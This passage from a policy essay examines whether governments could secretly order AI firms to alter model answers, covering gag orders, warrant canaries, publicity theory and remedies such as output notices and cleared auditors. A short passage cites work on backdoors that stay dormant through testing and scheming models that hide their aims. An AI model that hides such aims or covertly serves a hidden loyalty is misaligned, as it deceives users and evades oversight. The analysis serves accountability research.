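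The public got official confirmation that one order to Apple existed only after almost two years, a leak and several lawsuits. Apple is among the companies best able to pay for such litigation.

### Could a secret order change a model's answers?

The argument that a government could secretly order a company to change its AI model's behavior depends on four premises: some laws can compel companies to make technical changes, those laws apply to AI services, changing a model's behavior is a kind of help they cover, and people inside the company would obey the gag order.

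There is strong evidence that governments can compel technical changes. The British and Australian statutes authorize such orders, and the Apple notice shows that the British government issues them. American law is less clear because the San Bernardino case ended without a ruling, although Yahoo's scanner suggests that the secret court has been willing to order engineering work.

AI services probably fall under these laws, but courts don't seem to have ruled on it publicly. Australia's definition is the broadest. The British act covers services that help people create, manage or store communications, which describes a chatbot fairly well. In the United States, a user's question to a chatbot travels over the internet much as an email does, but its recipient is a machine run by the provider. Congress widened the definition of a service provider for Section 702 in 2024, which critics said could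 dramatically expand surveillance, according to CyberScoop. The national security letter statute exempts libraries that only offer internet access, but Congress has neither exempted chatbots nor named them as providers.

The third premise is much weaker. Suppose an agency suspects a man of recruiting for a violent group and orders the maker of his AI assistant to treat his account differently. If the agency wants his conversations, a warrant for data is enough. If the company normally deletes conversations, an order to keep his would change the product, but only to make data available, which is what British capability notices are for. An order to make the assistant answer him differently from everyone else, for instance by telling him less about a foreign war he wants to join, would be a new kind of demand.

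A British capability notice doesn't seem to cover changing a model's answers. It has to support warrants and other authorizations for surveillance or access to data, and a changed answer gives investigators no data. A national security notice under the same act is more likely to cover it. With a judicial commissioner's approval, such a notice can require a company in the UK to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, and it carries the same gag. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, conduct that the notice requires is "lawful for all purposes", even if it would otherwise be illegal. No public case shows whether the power extends to what a service tells its users.

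The Australian text comes closer because it lists modifying a service among the kinds of help. The ban on systemic weaknesses might not apply, since an answer isn't a form of electronic protection and a change to one man's account wouldn't affect a whole class of technology. The law's limit on concealment could matter more. Agencies can ask a company to conceal covert work, but not by making false or misleading statements. If the man asked the assistant whether it treated him like any other user and it answered yes, the order might have gone beyond the law. A court would first have to decide whether the assistant's reply counts as a statement by the company.

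American surveillance statutes seem to offer no good basis for secretly ordering a company to change how its AI model behaves, and the company could also challenge such an order as compelled speech. In China, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law could in principle cover almost anything. But the Chinese government already has public rules on content and a regulator that tests chatbots, so it would need an intelligence order mainly for unusual targets, such as a single user or customers abroad.

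The law's limits on purpose matter a great deal in the man's case, and the gag makes it hard to check whether they are followed. A judge might well approve of diverting a recruiter from a war. But if the man were a reporter who had embarrassed the minister, the same technical change could be used to hide a scandal from him, which no statute described here openly permits. Outsiders couldn't tell the two cases apart, because researchers testing the assistant from their own accounts would get normal answers in both. The man himself would not know that his assistant was loyal to the agency.

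Whether the gag would hold inside the company depends on the size of the change. Adding a line to the instructions for a single account might involve only a few engineers and a lawyer. Retraining a model also involves the people who prepare the data, run the tests and investigate odd results. Colleagues who haven't been told can find out quickly, as Yahoo's security team did. The American statute lets a company tell the employees whose help it needs to comply, but any of them might talk. The known cases are a biased sample, however, because nobody can count the gags that held.

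There appears to be no publicly known case, in any country, of a gagged order to change what an AI model tells people. This is only weak evidence that no such order exists, because gags are meant to keep orders secret. It is still some evidence, because reporters did expose the secret orders to Yahoo and Apple.

### A private letter with a public effect

The AI industry's closest equivalent to such an order apparently carried no gag. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the company published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which described the demand and apologized to customers. A US official confirmed to the press that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping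 US Order* (2026).

The government didn't publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis, so outside lawyers had to guess at the basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export-control law as the most likely one. Under that law, the department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a license. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Hengesbaugh hadn't seen the order either, but in *Thought for the week* expected it to rest partly on rules that treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

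The letter gave no details of the security concern, even to Anthropic, which had to infer that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

The directive limited who could use the models but did not change how the models answered. Customers noticed at once because the service stopped working, and Anthropic could tell them why. If the letter had instead required Fable to give vaguer answers on some subject and forbidden Anthropic to mention it, most users would have noticed nothing. The episode shows that the US government can intervene in a commercial model within hours by private letter, but it is little evidence of whether the government could secretly change the model's answers.

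A government can make an order public and still keep important criteria secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts American decisions about access to advanced models, which rest partly on a classified threshold, with the European Union's power to demand access under a published statute. The digital-rights group EFF, which helped persuade courts in the 1990s that software code is speech, objects to the directive on free-speech grounds. It considers export controls on software especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards.

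### The case for secrecy

Investigators have a good reason to keep some orders secret. A suspect who learns that the police are reading his messages will stop writing them, destroy evidence or warn his friends. Naming the company that received an order could also send criminals to its competitors. The British government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a suspect's home or car, and that the same should apply online. Its spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help.

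This argument is strongest for an order about one person during an investigation, and weaker for a general capability that affects millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Andrew Dwyer, a security researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, argues that a notice that can remove an encryption service from millions of users isn't like a live operation and shouldn't get the same protection. Martin also cites a 2018 essay by technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, who thought that the details of any such scheme would probably become public anyway and that criminals wouldn't simply switch services when that happened.

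Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. In 1993 the Clinton administration openly proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device built to let the government listen in. Lee, Loring and Ryan recount that Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a basic flaw in it the next year. A secret change to a model would get no such review. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that political training can have side effects on unrelated tasks such as writing code.

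A temporary gag on the order could be justified in the case of the suspected recruiter if the order itself were lawful. An order that changed the model's answers to every user would be closer to a policy, and a gag on it would hide the policy from the people subject to it.

### Canaries and counts

Some companies have tried to disclose secret orders indirectly with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has received no secret order of a certain kind. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement so that readers can infer it received one. Reddit included a warrant canary in its transparency report for 2014 but not in the next one. When users asked about it, Reddit's chief executive replied that he had been advised not to say anything either way.

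Warrant canaries depend on a legal distinction between forbidding someone to speak and forcing them to lie. American lawyers have argued that the government couldn't make a company keep publishing a false canary, but no court seems to have decided this. Australia has ruled out canaries for warrants to identify journalists' sources through phone and internet records, by making it a crime to disclose either that such a warrant exists or that it doesn't. A canary can also disappear because a new lawyer is nervous, and even a reliable one only shows readers that something has happened.

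Chatbots add a difficulty, because users can ask them directly whether a government has changed their answers. If an assistant refused to comment only to the affected user, the refusal would reveal the order. A company under a gag would therefore have to make the assistant give everyone the same noncommittal reply, and start before any order arrived. The British government applies the same logic when it neither confirms nor denies notices.

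The other compromise is to publish totals. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* notes that recipients may now disclose how far they have had to comply with such letters. But American law restricts companies to broad ranges, and even the narrowest starts at zero, so a company that reports 0 to 99 orders may have received none or dozens. Twitter spent more than nine years in court trying to publish exact figures and lost. The government also uses ranges in some of its own reports. A statute published on govinfo, the US government's document site, requires it to report, in ranges starting with 0 to 499, how many Americans it targeted with devices that record whom a person contacts.

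These totals were designed for surveillance, where the number of people affected is a reasonable measure of an order's importance. They would work badly for orders about a model's behavior, because one order could affect a single suspect or hundreds of millions of users. Either way, it would add one to a total that the company can report only as a range.

An AI developer could publish a narrower canary stating that no government has secretly ordered it to change its models' training, instructions or filters to alter their answers. If the statement disappeared, researchers would know to compare the new answers with older ones. They could probably find a change that applied to everyone, but not one confined to a single account.

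## When a state-imposed behavior counts as disclosed

A missing warrant canary suggests that a company has received a secret order, and a published surveillance statute shows what kinds of orders are possible, but both are only partial disclosures. Legal and political philosophers have long argued about how much of a rule a government must make public, and to whom. Their answers help decide when a behavior that a state imposes on an AI model is no longer secret.

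### What it takes to make a rule public

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. One is failing to publicize a rule to the people who are supposed to follow it, according to *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008). Others include making rules that nobody understands, changing them so often that people can't adapt, and enforcing rules that differ from the ones he announced. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022) says Fuller thought that nobody has a moral duty to obey a rule that the government has kept from them.

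In a passage quoted in *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (Benjamin, 2017), Fuller allowed that a legislature might have to hide its funding of research into a new weapon. But he could not imagine an emergency that would justify hiding a law that creates a new crime or changes the requirements for a valid will.

An order that an AI company must keep secret differs from both examples. It binds only the company, which has read it, so it literally meets Fuller's requirement. Users don't have to obey the order, but it changes the answers they get. Fuller mainly wanted to protect people who have to follow a rule, and for rules on chatbot content those are mostly companies. But he also disliked secrecy because it shields the government from public criticism, and that reason applies to users too.

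According to the Federation of American Scientists, the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill defines "secret law" as legal authorities that require compliance but that the government classifies or otherwise withholds from the public. China's unpublished directives to platforms fit this definition. A published statute can also have a secret part. Benjamin cites Rudesill's finding that American laws increasingly contain provisions that could give legal force to classified documents accompanying them. In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) argues that American courts have in effect endorsed the practice and that Congress has hardly objected.

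Benjamin also describes indirect secrecy, in which the government hands a public function to private companies without extending open-government laws to them. Information can then stay secret without anyone classifying it. Chinese companies' keyword lists are a good example, since the regulator may have no complete list to publish.

In his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a state that intends to break its promises to allies whenever its own survival is at stake. If it announced this, nobody would form an alliance with it, so the plan works only in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hypothetical publicity, because the test concerns what would happen if people knew, whether or not anyone tells them. Kant's test resembles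 the earlier test of whether a behavior would still work if everyone knew about it, and a chatbot that quietly favors a ruling family fails both.

Whether a plan passes Kant's publicity test depends on how generally the government describes it. "We will read this man's messages tonight" fails the test, but "the police may read a suspect's messages if a judge agrees" passes, even though both describe the same wiretap. A government could similarly defend a secret order to an AI company by pointing to the statute that allows such orders. Kant warned that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide their plans.

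Governments can also have legitimate reasons to give officials different rules from everyone else. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears conduct rules, which tell people how to behave, and officials hear decision rules, which tell them how to treat people. Suppose someone commits a crime because a gangster has threatened to kill him. The public hears only that the crime is forbidden, while judges hear that they shouldn't punish anyone who acted under such a threat. The law can then deter crime and still be merciful. Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems partly work like this, though he stresses that he isn't necessarily endorsing it.

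China's arrangement is similar in that the public can read Article 4, while companies and regulators work from keyword lists and test questions. But in Dan-Cohen's example the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, and people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. China's hidden lists, with entries like "150 years old", are often stricter than the published categories. Dan-Cohen also wonders in a footnote whether the public could work out the officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions, which is what researchers who test chatbots are trying to do.

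In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen compares government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is shallow if the public understands that the government is withholding something, and deep if a small group of officials hides the fact that it is withholding anything. A model's refusal that cites a law therefore leaves a shallow secret, while a silent omission leaves a much deeper one, at least for users who have never heard of the law.

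*Publicity and the Rule of Law* sets the higher standard of common knowledge, under which people should know what the law is, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. This standard is demanding, but it suits chatbots because people pass their answers around. A Russian who distrusts Alice can discount what it tells her about the war. If a cousin sends her the same text, she can't tell whether the cousin knew to discount it or whether the cousin's other readers will.

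### Five questions

Together, these ideas suggest five questions about any behavior that a state may have imposed on a model:

1. **Author:** Do people know that a state is behind it?
2. **Content:** Could an informed reader of the published rule predict the behavior?
3. **Trigger:** Do people know what sets it off?
4. **Timing:** Does the person affected learn of it in time to look elsewhere, object or go to court?
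5. **Checking:** Can anyone independent of the state and the company test it?

In the table, the answers about author and timing are for an ordinary user, while those about content and trigger are for someone who has read the relevant law. The last column shows whether outsiders can observe the behavior, even if they can't establish who wanted it.

| Behavior | Author | Content | Trigger | Timing | Checking |
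|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary assistant refuses and cites a press law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese developers reject training sources that are over 5% "illegal and unhealthy" | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | No | No |
| Kimi refuses questions about "Jiangyou police" | Mixed | No | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Models describe tanks in Beijing as a "military parade" | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | No | Yes |
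| Alice endorses Kremlin claims in Russian | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick won't criticize Cambodia's king | No state author found | No | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Google hides Holocaust denial in Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US agencies require "ideological neutrality" from chatbots they buy | Yes | Mixed | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Gemini limits election answers in India | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
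| Imaginary gagged order changes one suspect's assistant | No | No | No | No | Mixed |

It is unclear who authored Kimi's behavior because the law requires censorship in general, but outsiders don't know whether the regulator or an employee chose the word. Gemini's result is mixed because the Indian minister complained in public, but Google had already planned to limit election answers. When a model visibly refuses without giving the true reason, the timing is mixed because the user notices the gap but can't tell what caused it. The suspect's case is mixed because a judge may review the order beforehand, but no outsider can test the man's account.

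The questions about the author and the timing should carry the most weight, because they determine whether the people affected know whom the model is serving. A user who reads "a court order prevents me from naming this person" has learned what she needs, even if she couldn't have predicted the order. Someone who could have predicted a slant from the statute may still believe a slanted answer. Independent checks mainly help confirm that the company has answered the other questions honestly.

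Only two rows have a clear yes for timing. One is imaginary and the other is a search engine.

### Can a published law disclose everything done under it?

A government that has published its content law could argue as follows:

1. Anyone can read the law.
2. Anyone who reads it learns that companies must restrict certain answers.
3. Someone who knows about a restriction in general also knows about its particular uses.
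4. Therefore, everything that companies do under the law is disclosed.

A published law is available to everyone only in a weak sense. The English jurist William Blackstone retold a story that the Roman emperor Caligula wrote his laws in tiny letters and hung them on high pillars. Laws on a regulator's website are much easier to read, but a customer in Osaka who uses a Japanese model built on Qwen has no reason to look up Chinese law. The principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse doesn't apply here, because it is about people who have to obey the law, and this customer isn't bound by it.

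The weakest step is the one from the general restriction to its particular uses. The law on search warrants is public, but police who search a house must normally still show the owner a warrant or leave a copy. She needs to know that they searched her house, and on what grounds, so that she can check the warrant and complain if it is wrong. Similarly, a user who gets an incomplete answer needs to know that something was left out, and on what grounds.

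The argument does work for a narrow law whose effects are easy to see. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial comes close because it states fairly exactly what people may not claim, though even there Google adds a notice.

### Is obedience to the law a loyalty?

Another defense is that a law-abiding model isn't loyal to anyone, because loyalty means advancing a specific actor's interests, and a law is a general rule that applies no matter who benefits.

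That seems right for a ban on bomb-making instructions, but a law against insulting the king obviously benefits the king, even though it is general in form. And the Chinese models that helped with a petition in Canada but refused the same one in China weren't applying a general rule.

A defender of the law could answer that the state acts for all its citizens, so a model that serves the state serves them. Kant's essay contains a second, less famous principle that helps here. He thought that if a plan *needs* publicity to succeed, it is in harmony with both justice and politics. A rule about which side of the road to drive on is useless unless everyone knows it. A chatbot that warned citizens about a forbidden subject for their own protection would also have to tell them that the subject was forbidden. If the restriction works better when they don't notice it, it is harder to believe that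 it is for their benefit. (This isn't proof. Food safety standards protect people who have never heard of them.)

Appealing to motive wouldn't support the defense, because the definition of secret loyalty concerns what someone has made the model do. A company that complies because it fears losing its license isn't loyal in the everyday sense, but it can build in a bias as thoroughly as a devoted one. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media platforms already enforce ideological alignment on their staff. They think the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is blurred in human organizations and could vanish with autonomous AI. A reporter who dislikes the editorial line can at least argue, resign or talk to a rival paper.

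Obeying a law can be a form of loyalty to the state, but that loyalty is overt rather than secret if the company and the state openly acknowledge it.

### Does disclosure matter less than harm?

Someone could accept all of this and still think that we should worry about how much harm a model does, not about disclosure. An open loyalty can do more harm than a secret one. Robots that openly obey a president over the law, for example, are far more dangerous than an assistant that secretly avoids discussing a novel. On this view, we should rank state-imposed behaviors by harm and treat disclosure as a detail.

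The comparison is correct, and Kant's warning about overwhelming power explains why. A president who expects no resistance can announce the plan. Publishing a rule doesn't excuse it. Pomona College's notes make the related objection to Fuller that an evil commander would also need clear, well-publicized rules to get what he wants.

Disclosure still matters, because it affects what people can do about a harm. If the president announces the robots, opponents can go to court or campaign against them before they arrive, which they can't do if the plan is secret. Ranking behaviors by harm also requires information about them, so the harm of a well-hidden loyalty is the hardest to estimate. It makes more sense to judge how urgent a problem is by its harm, and use disclosure to judge whether the people affected can respond to it.

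Banerjee and Aarne rank threats to a model's integrity mostly by how hard they are to detect, so systematic political bias worries them least. It shows up when evaluators repeatedly ask about sensitive topics, whereas a backdoor can stay dormant through every test and a scheming model might hide its aims.

The paper argues that bias can do harm, for example if a whole country relied on a model that subtly favored the Chinese Communist Party in policy discussions and intelligence assessments. It also argues that bias is hard to remove, because developers train models on trillions of tokens (pieces of text) and can't easily trace a slant to particular examples. Later training can suppress the obvious signs and leave subtler ones. People disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so an official bias test could itself become political. If models learn to scheme, even bias may become much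 harder to detect.

The ranking is reasonable for a government agency with staff to run the tests, but it depends on state-imposed biases being more consistent than they are. Alice, for example, answers differently in Russian and English. Automated scoring can also miss slant, as it did in the study of Chinese images. A bias that a laboratory finds easily can still mislead everyone who uses the product. In the table, the "military parade" answers and Alice's answers about the war are both marked yes for checking and no for timing.

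### Comparing the remedies

After its test of ten models, the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training through to regular reviews after release
- publish a policy on government demands that conflict with international human rights law
- give users a clear and specific notice when a restriction has blocked or influenced an answer, naming the jurisdiction and the restriction
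- look for restrictive speech laws that their models have learned unintentionally, report what they find and correct it
- explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build on their models, in standard documents such as system cards.

These proposals have worked elsewhere. The Board earlier told Meta to notify users when it removed their posts at a government's request. Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that users were getting the notices.

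In its summary, the Board asks for notices about legal restrictions, company policy and informal government pressure, but its closing section mentions only legal restrictions. The broader version would be more useful because notices limited to legal restrictions would miss informal pressure, such as a minister's phone call. The Board doesn't explain what a company should do if the law forbids it to disclose a request. Disclosure after a delay and inspection by auditors with security clearance could both help in that case.

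| Remedy | Who learns of the behavior, and when | What it can miss | Under a gag order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the output | The user, immediately | Slant from training | Impossible |
| Reports of government demands | Anyone who reads them, months later | Restrictions that a company adopts by guessing | Broad ranges at best |
| Disclosure after a delay | The person affected or the public, perhaps years later | Harm that can't be undone | Possible if the gag ends |
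| Inspection by cleared auditors | A few auditors, while the order is in force | Whatever they lack the time or access to find | Possible if the law lets the company talk to them |

A notice in the output is the only one of these remedies that reliably reaches users in time, and OpenAI has promised one for legal omissions in its consumer products. But a company can't let the model write the notice, because a model's stated reasons are unreliable. For example, a notice based on Gemini 3 Pro's mention of lèse-majesté might wrongly attribute a restriction to Thailand when no Thai official had requested it. The software should generate the notice from the company's list of restrictions.

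Users may still get no notice when training has slanted a model's answers. A permanent label on the product, such as "The developer trained this model to comply with Chinese content rules," could partly address this. The Board similarly suggests that companies with clear preferences for or against certain governments should tell the public.

Reports of demands show patterns better, such as one ministry complaining about the same subject every month. They are also the most practical way to expose informal pressure. But they would miss much of what happens in China, where companies restrict answers without waiting for a demand.

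Disclosure after a delay suits investigations. Under American wiretap law, a judge normally has to notify the people named in an order within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone this for good cause. With a similar rule, the suspected recruiter could have learned afterward that an agency had changed his assistant's answers. It would have been too late to look for information elsewhere, but he could still have sued. Delay is much harder to defend when an order changes the answers that everyone gets. For example, voters might learn that their chatbots' answers had favored the government only after the election, when they could no longer change their votes.

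Auditors with security clearances could read the order and test the model while the order was still secret. They might find that a company had gone further than the order required, or that a change meant for one account had spread to others. The Foundation for American Innovation's argument about conflicts of interest also applies here, so the auditors should answer to a court or the legislature, not to the executive that issues the orders.

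A gag order therefore rules out the notice and removes most of what the reports would contain. A company could still publish its policy on government demands and look for restrictions that its model learned by accident, because neither reveals an order. The other two remedies, later disclosure and telling an auditor, depend on how the legislature writes the gag. Britain's gag has no end date, so the order may never be disclosed. To tell an auditor, a company would need the FBI's approval under an American national security letter and the minister's permission in Britain. A legislature could solve both problems by putting an expiry date for the gag in the statute and naming the auditors whom a company may always tell.

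As another safeguard, Manes proposes that US courts not interpret a statute as allowing secret law unless the statute clearly says so. If courts applied that rule to orders about AI models, an agency that wanted to change a chatbot's answers in secret couldn't rely on a vague phrase about "assistance". It would have to ask Congress for the power, and Congress would normally debate the request in public.
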